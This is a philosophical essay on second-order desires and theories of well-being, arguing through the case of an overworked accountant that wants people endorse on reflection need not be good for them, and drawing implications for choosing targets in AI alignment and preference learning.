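# When what people want to want is not good for them: a limit on aligning AI to human desires

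## Wants, wants about wants, and a person's good

People have wants about their wants, which philosophers call second-order wants. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette and wish she did not. Philosophers use second-order wants to explain what makes a desire a person's own. Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve the right ends, also use them. An AI that gives people whatever they want in the moment can harm them, so many proposals aim it instead at the wants that people endorse on reflection, or at the wants they would have with fuller information and clearer thinking. Those wants are not obviously a safe guide to what is good for the people who have them.

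Suppose an accountant named Ruth gets into bed at eleven and watches cooking videos until one. She has some desire to work on the unfinished accounts on her laptop, and she wishes it were stronger. Her senior colleagues seem to want to work past midnight, and she would like to want that too. But she has slept five hours a night since the spring, her blood pressure is up and she snaps at her children. It would be better for her to turn off the light at eleven. An assistant program on her phone could serve her choice by queuing the next video, her second-order want by opening the spreadsheet, or her good by dimming the screen.

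Three questions about Ruth are easy to confuse: which of her wants is most her own, which it would benefit her to satisfy, and which the assistant should act on. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, someone could think that the ambition is truly Ruth's, that sleep would be better for her, and that the assistant should still leave her to watch her videos.

### Frankfurt's addicts

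Most of the vocabulary comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will* (1982). A first-order want is a want for anything other than a change in one's own wants, such as a cigarette or a promotion. A second-order want is a want to have, to lack or to be moved by some other want. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order wants and even make choices, but that only humans want their wants to be different.

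A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who gives psychotherapy to drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving felt like. So he wants a real craving for the drug, one that would incline him to some extent to take it. But he does not want to take it, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he could not give in. Giving him the drug now might satisfy no desire he has.

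The doctor has a second-order desire but lacks a *second-order volition*, Frankfurt's term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A man who wants to act on his desire to concentrate on his work has such a volition. He can want this only if he already has the desire, though he may not end up acting on it. Ruth is in the same position, because she does want, faintly, to finish the accounts.

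Frankfurt then compared three addicts with the same physical addiction, all of whom take the drug.

The *unwilling addict* hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he sides with the desire to refrain. Frankfurt argued that by taking sides, the addict makes that desire "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other. This is why he can sensibly complain that a force other than his own drives him to take the drug, even though the craving is literally his.

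The *wanton* has first-order wants but no second-order volitions. He may feel the same conflict between craving and aversion, and he may be clever about getting the drug. But he doesn't care which desire he acts on, because he never asks whether he wants to be moved by the desires that move him. Frankfurt counted animals and very young children as wantons and allowed that some adults might be too.

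The *willing addict* is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt denied that the addict's will is free, because the craving would make him take the drug whatever he thought of it. Yet he takes the drug freely, since he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and he may be morally responsible for taking it.

The willing addict is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a person's good from her second-order wants. He wants the drug and wants to be moved by that desire, but this agreement doesn't show that the drug is good for him. Frankfurt did not think it did. In a footnote, he grants that a person may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming second-order volitions, and he places no restriction on the grounds for them. His theory concerns whose will is at work when someone acts, and it has critics even there. Watson objected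 that a higher-order desire is just one more desire, with no special authority.

Everyday examples can hide the difference between what a person wants to want and what is good for her. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a study of how recommendation algorithms affect authenticity, restates Frankfurt's view with a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to be a painter. On Brown's account, she would have to quit and try her best at painting to live authentically. Most readers will assume that painting would also be better for her. The endorsed want and the person's good seem to coincide in cases like hers, unlike in Ruth's, so it is easy to treat them as the same thing.

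### Three theories of what is good for a person

The claim that Ruth's good lies in sleep is about her *well-being*. Philosophers use the word for what is good for a person in itself, not for what is good only as a means, like medicine, or for what is morally good. Giving to charity, for example, may be morally admirable without being good for the giver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry follows the standard division of theories of well-being into three families.

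*Hedonism* is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For Jeremy Bentham, the value of a pleasure depended on how long it lasts and how intense it is. An awkward result is that a long enough life of an oyster's dim contentment would be better than eighty good human years. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this by ranking some pleasures above others in quality, though critics doubt that a view is still hedonism if it says nobility adds to a pleasure's value. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as those of writing a great novel, without your knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. Some hedonists answer that the intuition against the machine is itself a habit of mind that increases pleasure,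 because people enjoy more when they pursue things other than enjoyment.

*Desire theories* hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. They handle the machine easily, because someone who wants to write a novel does not get her wish by hallucinating that she has written one. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) lists two further attractions: the theory ties what is good for someone to what she herself values, and it gives a single account of what good things have in common. The difficulty is deciding which wants count. If only present wants count, a teenager who is angry with his mother and wants to shoot himself to spite her would benefit from doing so. If all the wants in a life count equally, taking Derek Parfit's imaginary drug would make a life go better. The drug gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, which is always satisfied because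 the supply is free and endless. One repair gives priority to wants about the shape of one's whole life, such as wanting not to become an addict, which closely resemble second-order wants. But an orphan brought up in a monastery may want to remain a monk only because he has no idea what the lives of a cook or a gardener are like. Desire theorists can respond by counting *idealised* wants, the ones a person would have if fully informed. John Rawls imagined a hard case for this version, in which a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this life would be best for her, while others think the example shows that something is wrong with the theory.

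According to *objective list theories*, goods such as knowledge and friendship benefit a person for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Some versions explain the list, for instance by claiming that each item perfects human nature, while others hold that the items have nothing in common except that each makes a life better. Critics usually call these theories elitist because they seem to imply that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. A hybrid theory partly answers this complaint by requiring that a person also enjoy or want a good before it benefits her, and a list can include autonomy, which means living one's life by one's own judgment. No theory of well-being settles how anyone should treat Ruth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a person can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still reject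 paternalism, which means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good.

A hedonist and a list theorist can both explain fairly quickly why Ruth should sleep. A desire theorist first has to say which of her wants count, and proposals to align AI with people's wants depend on the same choice.

### How an AI learns what people prefer

*Preference learning* means training an AI on people's choices or ratings so that it produces what they prefer. Developers turn to it where there is no right answer to check, as when the question is which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. It also helps that people can judge between two answers far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the main technique for chatbots, describes three steps:

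1. Developers take a model that merely continues text and train it on examples of good answers, so that it responds to questions.
2. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. From these comparisons the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score.
3. The chatbot produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

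The step from comparisons to scores usually rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of the accompanying course, calls the backbone of reward modelling. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the choices people made.

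Lambert notes that a winning answer need not be correct, since it only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and both answers may be wrong. The single score also combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the rater's taste. Developers now combine this method with others, including training on problems whose answers a program can check, but it remains the main way of fitting a model to human preferences. It also doesn't capture people's wants about their wants. Lambert cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed in 1984 that people have preferences about their preferences. When a rater picks the more flattering answer, the method records her choice but not whether she is glad to like flattery.

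The same gap appears when systems learn from behaviour. Economists call the preferences they infer from people's choices *revealed preferences*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that much of machine learning inherits the economists' assumption that people choose, roughly and with some random error, whatever they value most. On that assumption an occasional lapse is random error, but Ruth watches her videos every night, so a system that inferred her values from her evenings would assign them a high value. Social media feeds work similarly. Brown reproduces a simplified ranking formula in which the predicted chance of a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, with deductions for probable clickbait and low-quality news. The deductions offer some protection, but no term in the formula represents whether the user wants to want this content.

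### What an AI could aim at

Choices are only one possible *alignment target*, the thing an AI is meant to serve. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) described six possible targets, mostly with one person and one AI in mind, and found a difficulty with each.

| Target | What the AI does | A difficulty Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
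| Expressed intentions | What she means by the instruction | She may intend something foolish or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | People often choose what harms them |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | She might still want to harm herself or others |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for her | Her interest can conflict with other people's claims |
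| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | People disagree about which values, and about who should choose them |

The rows on preferences matter most for Ruth. Gabriel explains why people may prefer things that harm them: they may not know the consequences, they may suffer from addiction, they may discount the future steeply, or they may want to hurt themselves. Preferences are also *adaptive*, meaning that people with few options learn to want little. Better information would help people who don't know the consequences, but Gabriel follows David Hume in holding that a person can know all the facts, reason well about means and still pursue an end that harms her. Some philosophers respond by defining rationality more strictly, so that a rational person could not devote her life to counting grass. Gabriel does not take this approach because philosophers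 agree so little about which ends are rational. He would instead align AI with values, because moral principles can combine a person's directions with limits on what the AI may do for her or to others.

Second-order wants have no row of their own. Like revealed preferences, they belong to the person as she is now, with whatever ignorance and bad influences she has. But behaviour is poor evidence of them, since the unwilling addict and the willing one both take the drug. Ruth could bring hers into the top rows by telling the assistant to lock the video app at eleven and open the accounts. The AI would then be serving her second-order want because she had made it an instruction.

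Idealised wants belong in the row for informed preferences. Some proposals use an ideal adviser, an imagined and fully informed version of Ruth who says what the actual Ruth should want. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, proposed in 2004, extends the idea to everyone, so that an AI would do what humanity would want if it knew more and were more as it wishes to be. Gabriel suggests that informed preferences may come closer to people's "authentic" ones. That addresses which wants are a person's own, but Gabriel's worry about self-harm shows that it's still an open question whether satisfying those wants would be good for the person.

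### The problem in outline

Recent writing on AI often starts from the gap between what people reward in the moment and what they say they want. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that people say they value accuracy and honesty in an AI but then reward answers that agree with them. They would hold AI to standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, which they present as what people, on reflection, aspire to in an AI. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) similarly objects that training counts as success whatever the user endorses at the end of a turn, though this endorsement is quick approval rather than a reflective judgment. The paper proposes measuring later outcomes, such as regret and progress towards the user's goals.

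Both papers find fault with momentary approval, and they turn to different things to correct it: Kazeev and Phan appeal to what people aspire to, the other paper to how things turn out for them. Ruth's case shows that these can come apart. The worry about relying on aspirations runs as follows:

1. What people choose can harm them, so an AI that serves their choices can harm them too.
2. The natural remedy is to serve the wants they endorse.
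3. People can endorse wants that are bad for them, so the remedy needs a remedy: serve the wants they would endorse with full information and clear thinking.
4. Idealising in this way either leaves some harmful wants in place or removes them with the help of a standard that did not come from the person's wants.

Each step is open to dispute, and the sections that follow test them in turn.

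## Why wants about wants are given authority

Serving the wants that people endorse assumes that when someone wants something and wishes they didn't want it, the wish should prevail. This seems obvious for an addict who hates his craving, but it is hard to say why, because the wish is also just a want, and often the weaker one. Philosophers have offered several explanations, but few of them concern what is good for the addict.

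### Taking sides

Frankfurt's explanation starts from the difference between having conflicting desires and caring which one you act on. The wanton addict has both a craving and an aversion to it, but he can't win or lose the struggle between them because he doesn't care which one moves him. The unwilling addict wants the aversion to prevail, so he loses when the craving moves him, and becomes, in Frankfurt's phrase, a "passive bystander" to what he does.

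Frankfurt also compared freedom of the will to freedom of action. A person acts freely, roughly, when she does what she wants to do, and her will is free when she can want what she wants to want. An animal may be free to run in any direction and still lack freedom of the will, because it has no view about which of its desires should move it. Frankfurt thought it easy to see why people care about this freedom, since having it satisfies their second-order desires and lacking it frustrates those desires. But he also thought a person could have all the freedom he could conceive of and still lack other good things in life.

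In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), David Lewis used second-order wants to explain what value is. He proposed that something is a value if and only if people would value it under ideal conditions, and that to value something is to desire to desire it. His example was a thoughtful addict who craves his drugged euphoria and may hate himself for craving it. The addict desires the high but doesn't value it. He values an ordinary, sober state of mind, which he doesn't currently desire but would like to.

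Lewis defines valuing as desiring to desire. If valuing were just desiring, the addict's craving would count as valuing, and if it were believing something to be good, the definition would be circular. A desire to desire avoids both problems and keeps valuing linked to motivation. Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a paper from the same symposium as Lewis's, explains that theorists treat the favourable attitude as a kind of desire because this ties believing an act right to wanting to do it. Lewis's definition does not make everything a person wants to want good. The addict's second-order desire shows what he values now, but only what people would value under ideal conditions counts as a value.

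### Ranking one's own preferences

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey gave these ideas a notation in *Preferences among Preferences* (1974). A preference compares two options, and Jeffrey treated having a certain preference as one more thing that a person can rank. Let V be an evening on which Ruth, the accountant with the unfinished accounts, watches cooking videos, and let W be an evening on which she works. If ≻ means "ranks above", her position is

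$$V \succ W$$

$$(W \succ V) \succ (V \succ W)$$

On the first line, Ruth prefers videos to work. On the second, she would rather be someone who prefers work to videos. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the first is about how she spends her evening and the second is about which preferences she has.

The economist Amartya Sen wanted a similar structure for a different reason. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he complained that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, moral views and actual choices. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that people sometimes act from what Sen called commitment. Someone who feels no worse after learning of torture may still think it wrong and be ready to help stop it. Commitment, Sen wrote, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". To represent it, he proposed ranking preference rankings themselves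 by their moral merit. A diner who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more" ranks preferring the vegetarian dish above her actual preference for lamb. She may then order the vegetarian dish, though she would enjoy the lamb more.

This is awkward for anyone who hopes second-order preferences will point to a person's good. The diner may be right to skip the lamb, but if her reason is moral, she may be worse off for it. Sen also thought economists could not discover commitments just by watching what people choose, and would need introspection and discussion as well.

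The notation leaves open what Ruth should do tonight. On one view, her second-order preference adds some weight to working. Suppose she rates an evening of videos 10 and an evening of work 6, before counting her wish to prefer work. If that wish adds 3, work totals 9 and she should still watch videos. If it adds 5, work totals 11 and she should work. On another view, her second-order preference always overrides her first-order one, so she should work whatever the numbers are. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a rule of this sort for AI systems.

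The always-wins view gives strange results when the second-order preference is weak. A man in a dentist's chair might badly want an anaesthetic but mildly wish he preferred to do without, because he admires the Stoics. On this view he should refuse the injection. Adding weight avoids that result but risks counting the same thing twice. If Ruth wishes she preferred work because she thinks the accounts are important, the 6 may already reflect their importance.

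A second-order preference may also have no bearing on the choice itself and only give a person reason to change her wants. Frankfurt's doctor wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his patients, but this gives him no reason to take it. Ruth could be in a similar position. Suppose she would rate an evening of willing, absorbed work 12, videos 10 and reluctant work 6. That fully explains why she wishes she preferred work. But her desire to work is faint tonight, so if an assistant opens the spreadsheet, she gets the evening she rates 6. Her wish is a reason to cultivate the desire, perhaps by starting with a part of the accounts that she likes. It supports working tonight only if reluctant practice would help the desire grow, or if she also wants tonight's faint desire to be the one that moves her. In that last case she has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, and we again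 have to decide how much it should count.

### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, an essay of 1975, Watson argued that moving up an order cannot by itself give a want authority. His objection to Frankfurt runs as follows:

1. Frankfurt has to explain why the desire to refrain is more truly the unwilling addict's own.
2. His explanation is that the addict has a second-order volition in its favour.
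3. But this volition is itself a desire. Adding it to the conflict increases the number of contenders without giving any of them a special place.
4. The addict might not care whether his second-order volition wins. He would then be a wanton about his second-order desires, just as Frankfurt's wanton is about his first-order ones.
5. If the volition gets its standing from a third-order desire, the same question arises about the third-order desire, and so on without end.
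6. If the addict just refuses to go any higher, the stopping point is arbitrary. If he stops because he has committed himself, then the commitment is what gives the desire its authority, and its order is beside the point.

Watson added that people mostly commit themselves to courses of action, such as finishing the accounts, rather than to desires. If commitment is what matters, the explanation may not need second-order wants.

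Lewis's definition avoids the fifth step. If valuing something is wanting to want it, then a third-order desire is only a wish to value it, and nobody needs such a wish to have values. But a critic can still ask why valuing, defined this way, should prevail over plain desiring. Harmony between first- and second-order desires does not answer this either. Watson pointed out in his introduction to *Free Will* that the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to love their servitude, might have second-order volitions that govern what they do.

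### Wholeheartedness

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. In the 1971 essay he wrote that when a person identifies decisively with one of her desires, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by her desire to concentrate has decided that no further question remains. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, finds this makeshift and compares it to Bertrand Russell's rule for keeping paradoxes out of set theory, which banned the statements that produced them. Norris also objects that Frankfurt never explains what gives higher-order desires the authority to override lower-order ones.

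In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt tried to show that ending the series of higher-order wants need not be arbitrary. A person who has added up a column of figures can check the answer, then check the check, and so on forever. He might stop because he is tired, but if he stops because he is confident that further checks would give the same result, he has a good reason. By 1992, in *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt no longer thought that identifying with a desire required a special act. He held instead that a person is wholehearted about a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning she understands her own state well enough and has no interest in changing it. This satisfaction is an absence of restlessness rather than a further want, so it does not need a want above it.

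This stops the regress, but it doesn't answer most of Norris's complaint. A sum has a right answer, and someone who expects further checks to agree has evidence that he has found it. It is less clear what a person could be confident of when she stops questioning a desire. If she is confident that she would go on feeling the same way, that is a prediction about her feelings and doesn't show that they should prevail. The willing addict could make the same prediction. If she is confident that the thing is worth wanting, then the desire gets its authority from her judgement of worth.

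### Valuing as judging good

Watson preferred to start from that judgement. He contrasted David Hume's view of practical reason, that it works out how to get what a person already desires, with Plato's view that it also judges what is worth having and that such judgements can move people to act. Watson thought people could be obstructed by their own desires only if something like Plato's view was correct.

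On this picture, a person can desire something without valuing it at all. Watson imagined a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees no value in the drowning, not even a small value that her love for the child outweighs. Cases like hers are rare. More often a person sees some good in what she desires but desires it out of proportion to its value, as Ruth may with her videos.

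For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would, in a cool and honest moment, say make up a good and defensible life. Something else may move her to act, and her actions are unfree to the extent that her motives differ from her values. Her values have an authority over her that her desires lack, because they are the standpoint from which she judges everything else. She can reject any one of them, but only by relying on others. If she tried to reject them all at once, she would have no standpoint left from which to judge them.

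Second-order wants are then by-products of judgements about what it is best to do. Suppose Ruth judges it best, all things considered, to finish the accounts. The same considerations give her a reason to want her desire to work, rather than her desire to watch videos, to determine what she does. This second-order volition has authority only because her judgement does.

This gives a way to test Ruth's wish. She may think that working past midnight is worth the lost sleep, or she may simply want to be like her senior colleagues. Watson noticed that some attitudes resemble values but come only from upbringing. A person can be strongly averse to divorce, call it wicked and feel guilty at the thought of it, yet see no reason to stay in her marriage. Her aversion, like hunger, is not a judgement. In a paper that Watson included in the same collection, Charles Taylor distinguished two ways of reflecting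 on desires. A hungry man who delays lunch so that he can swim first is only arranging to satisfy both desires. A frightened man who refuses to run away because it would be cowardly is judging what kind of person to be. We can't tell which kind of reflection produced a want just from knowing that it is second-order.

Watson's proposal also has difficulties. He admitted that a strong desire can influence a person's judgement while it lasts, which makes it hard to tell what her values are. In a later paper, *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he conceded that people sometimes enthusiastically do things they don't judge best, without feeling estranged from what they are doing. So judging something good may not be the same as making it one's own.

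Watson's theory is about what people judge to be good, and they can be wrong. One of his examples is a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason at all to act on them. The man's values are plainly opposed to his desires, but if he is wrong about the devil, those values may be doing him more harm than the desires would.

### Acting well against one's considered view

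Nomy Arpaly has described people whose feelings guide them better than their judgement does. In *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000), she imagined Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry who has always believed that the degree is right for her. As the programme goes on, Emily becomes restless and sad and finds it hard to work. She is responding to things she has noticed but doesn't consider when she deliberates, such as that the research doesn't use her talents and that the students who are happy there are very unlike her. One day she quits on impulse. She calls herself lazy and irrational, but feels a relief she can't explain. Years later, happy in another job, she sees what had been bothering her and concludes that it was irrational to stay so long.

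Arpaly also uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. When Huck gets the chance, he can't do it, and he blames his own bad character. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he has come to see Jim as a person and is moved by that. Although Huck's case concerns what is morally right and Emily's mainly concerns what is good for her, in both, anyone who helped the person act on their considered view would have made things worse.

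These examples do not show that impulses are generally wiser than reflection. Arpaly stipulates that Emily's feelings respond to good reasons, and another student with the same restlessness might only need a holiday. A defender of reflection can also point out that Emily eventually endorses quitting, so reflective endorsement still settles the question once she understands her situation. But an assistant advising Emily in her third year would have had only her endorsement at that time, which was of the doctorate.

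### Which desires people count as the true self

Much of the support for Frankfurt's view comes from intuitions about cases like that of the unwilling addict, whose craving does not seem to be part of who he really is. The natural explanation is that he rejects the craving, but psychologists have found another.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran experiments on what people take to be another person's "true self". In the first study, 130 participants read about people who had changed for the better, for the worse or in a morally neutral way, such as coming to prefer a different kind of pet. For each change, participants said whether it came from the person's true self (the deepest and most essential part of him), from a surface self learned from other people, or from neither. They were more likely to attribute a change to the true self when it was for the better. In a second study, 201 participants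 judged changes that liberals tend to approve of and changes that conservatives tend to approve of, and their own values affected their answers.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. Each participant judged four good changes, four bad ones and four neutral ones, and on average traced 2.72 of the good changes, 2.14 of the bad and 1.46 of the neutral to the true self. For example, 65% saw the true self in someone's recovery from alcoholism, but only 35% saw it when someone became an alcoholic. The effect was roughly half the size Newman and colleagues reported, and it did not hold for every story. Participants saw the true self more often in a boss who changed for the worse (59%) than in one who changed for the better (44%), and a story about a romantic partner showed no reliable difference.

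The political result was much stronger than in the original. Participants rated how far a change showed the true self emerging, on a nine-point scale. Liberals gave an average of 6.11 to changes such as a sexist becoming egalitarian and 4.89 to changes such as an atheist becoming religious. Conservatives gave averages of 5.57 and 6.63 respectively. Participants in both studies were also somewhat more inclined to see the true self in changes they thought fitted social norms.

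The people in these stories change over time, but none of them has a want about a want. Other experiments come closer to Frankfurt's cases. When participants read about a man who is attracted to men but believes that homosexuality is wrong, liberals are more likely to say that the attraction is part of his true self, and conservatives are more likely to say that the belief is. Both groups read about the same reflective view, but they differ in whether they share it.

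Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, uses this research to argue that philosophers have misread their favourite example. He asks readers to compare three versions of a story about a woman called Sandra:

| What Sandra feels | What she wishes | Where people tend to see her true self |
|---|---|---|
| A craving for heroin | That she did not crave it | In the wish |
| An aversion to heroin | That she could lose it and use heroin with her friends | In the aversion |
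| A strong pull towards studying subject A | That she could stop wanting A and concentrate on subject B | In the pull towards A |

If rejecting a desire put it outside the true self, people would side with Sandra's wish in all three cases. They do so only in the first, where the desire she rejects is for something bad. The third case is the fairest test because readers have no opinion about which subject is better, and Knobe reports that most people there side against reflection. He suggests that philosophers were misled by a correlation. The urges people reject on reflection are usually bad, so it is easy to mistake an effect of the badness for an effect of the rejection. Knobe gives no figures for the Sandra stories, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments on moral change, but the second and third cases are still a problem for anyone who relies on the first.

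A defender of Frankfurt can reply that popular opinion does not settle what makes a desire someone's own, since people may be biased towards finding goodness deep inside others. Nor could a survey refute the separate claim that second-order wants *should* prevail. But the findings remove much of that claim's support. If the heroin story is persuasive mainly because heroin is bad for Sandra, it can't show that her second-order want has authority when what she wants to want is bad for her. The findings also give a reason to distrust anyone, including a designer of AI systems, who claims to be serving a user's "authentic" wants, because that person is likely to see the wants they already approve of as the authentic ones.

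None of the philosophical accounts of ownership supports the assumption that a want which is fully a person's own must also be good for her. The habit of seeing the true self as good makes that assumption easy to make. Suppose Ruth resolves her conflict in favour of late nights. She judges the work worth the lost sleep, wants to want it, and feels no inclination to reconsider. Her ambition would then be her own by Frankfurt's standard and by Watson's, and she would value what it aims at by Lewis's definition, but she would still be sleeping five hours a night and her blood pressure would still be too high.

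## How what people want to want can be bad for them

Ruth's wish to want late nights could harm her even if she never acquires the desire, because she might spend months trying and end up tired and disappointed in herself. If she does acquire it, she might ruin her health by acting on it. The new desire might also crowd out others, so that she no longer minded missing time with her children. Other harmful second-order wants also differ in how they do harm. They can come from a false belief, a lack of options, a habit of restraint or an illness. The three theories of well-being sometimes differ on what has gone wrong, and on whether anything has gone wrong at all.

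### Mistaken beliefs

Online discussions of second-order wants often use two characters, Mimi and Larry. Mimi is addicted to heroin, wishes she didn't want it and may go into rehab to lose the craving. Larry is attracted to his friend Ted, but he grew up believing that homosexuality is disgusting and wrong, so he desperately wants the attraction to go away. Both want to be rid of a strong desire, yet many people who hear the two stories hope that Mimi loses her craving and that Larry stops wanting to lose his attraction.

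A hedonist can say that heroin will bring Mimi more pain than pleasure, and that a relationship with Ted would probably make Larry happy. An objective list theorist can add that love is good for people and that Larry is cutting himself off from it. A desire theorist will find it harder to explain why Larry's wish is bad for him, because the wish is as much his desire as the attraction is. But she can point out that he also wants companionship, sex and someone to share a home with, and that he frustrates all these desires by suppressing the attraction.

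A common reply is that Larry doesn't really have the second-order want. He wants to do the right thing, and he falsely believes that being attracted to men is wrong. If he learned better, the wish would vanish and he would lose nothing he cares about. Mimi's conflict is different, because heroin damages her health, work and friendships, and no new information would change that. If someone invented a harmless heroin, she might stop minding that she wanted it.

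This explains why the two wishes seem so different, but it doesn't show that Larry has no second-order want. Mimi's wish depends on her beliefs about what heroin does to her, just as his depends on a belief about what is right. If depending on a further aim made a second-order want unreal, hers would be unreal too. Correcting Larry's belief also might not remove his wish, because his disgust could persist after he stopped seeing any reason for it, like the aversion to divorce in Watson's example.

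The reply also treats Larry's error as a lack of knowledge, while someone who shares his religion would say he has made no error. Evidence might bear on his belief if it rests on a factual claim, such as that a god has forbidden the attraction, but if it is a basic moral conviction, correcting it requires a moral premise he doesn't accept. He could also have a similar wish without any false belief. If he lived in a remote town with no other openly gay men and couldn't afford to leave, he might sensibly wish to be attracted to women as well, to improve his chances of finding a partner.

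Whether Larry's wish harms him also depends on what happens when people try to fulfil it. In 2009, an American Psychological Association task force reviewed 83 studies from 1960 to 2007 and concluded that attempts to change sexual orientation are unlikely to succeed and carry some risk of harm. Most of the studies dated from before 1981, and few were rigorous enough to show what the treatment had caused. The best-known positive result came from the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who in 2003 reported telephone interviews with 200 people. He had recruited only people who already claimed some change, many of them through organisations that promoted such therapy. In 2012 he withdrew his conclusion and apologised, because he had no way of knowing whether their accounts were true.

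Later research has concentrated on harm. John Blosnich and colleagues (2020) analysed a US survey of 1,518 gay, lesbian, bisexual and other sexual-minority adults, about 7% of whom had gone through attempts to change their orientation. After adjustment for abuse and other bad experiences in childhood, that group had nearly twice the odds of ever having considered suicide. The survey can't show that trying to change orientation caused this, since people in distress may be more likely to seek such therapy or to have families who push them into it. The sociologist Paul Sullins reanalysed the data in 2022 and argued that much of the suicidal thinking had begun before the therapy, which the original team disputed. A randomised trial would give stronger evidence, but researchers could hardly assign people to a treatment that professional bodies consider harmful. There is no good evidence that the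 therapy works, and the evidence that it does harm is suggestive but contested.

Larry's case would be different if a pill could painlessly do what therapy can't. He would lose interest in Ted, perhaps fall in love with a woman, and live at peace with his church. A hedonist or a desire theorist couldn't say in advance that this would be worse for him, and a list theorist would find love in both lives. Without such a pill, much of the harm to Larry comes from pursuing a want he has almost no chance of fulfilling.

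### Wants that fit a lack of options

Other people do come to want what they think they should, and that may be bad for them. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after Aesop's fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when someone stops wanting a thing because she can't have it, through a process she neither notices nor controls. He contrasted this with character planning, in which a person deliberately trains herself to want what she can get. Character planning begins with a second-order want, and adaptation can shape such wants even though it needn't begin with one. For example, a girl whose family tells her that good daughters have no ambitions may come to wish that hers would fade.

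Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Because they knew no other way of living, they apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to think about it. Nussbaum concluded that satisfied desires are a poor guide to how well people's lives are going. She proposed judging instead by a list of capabilities, things every person should be able to do and be, such as having good health and enough to eat.

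If the women had truly stopped wanting clean water, going without it frustrated no desire for it. Chris Heathwood, one of the desire theory's main defenders, grants in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) that a person who adapts completely to his predicament gets everything he wants, that his case seems unfortunate, and that the theory may be unable to explain why. A defender can still count dirty water as bad for the women because it makes people ill, and illness frustrates desires that people rarely lose by adapting, such as the desire not to be in pain.

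*Servility and Self-Respect* (Thomas Hill, 1973) describes a *deferential wife* who wears the clothes her husband likes, moves wherever he wants to live and considers her friendships unimportant compared with his plans. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does she thinks they matter less than his. She believes this is a wife's proper role, takes pride in it and seems happy. Suppose she still occasionally feels annoyed and wishes she didn't. That second-order want supports her subordination, even though she is not ill and mostly gets what she wants.

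Hill objected on moral grounds that she failed to understand or properly value her own rights. He didn't need to claim that doing so would make her happier. For a hedonist or a desire theorist, her life may be going well. A list theorist who counts autonomy as a good can say that she is missing something, but then has to hold that autonomy is good for a woman who neither wants nor misses it.

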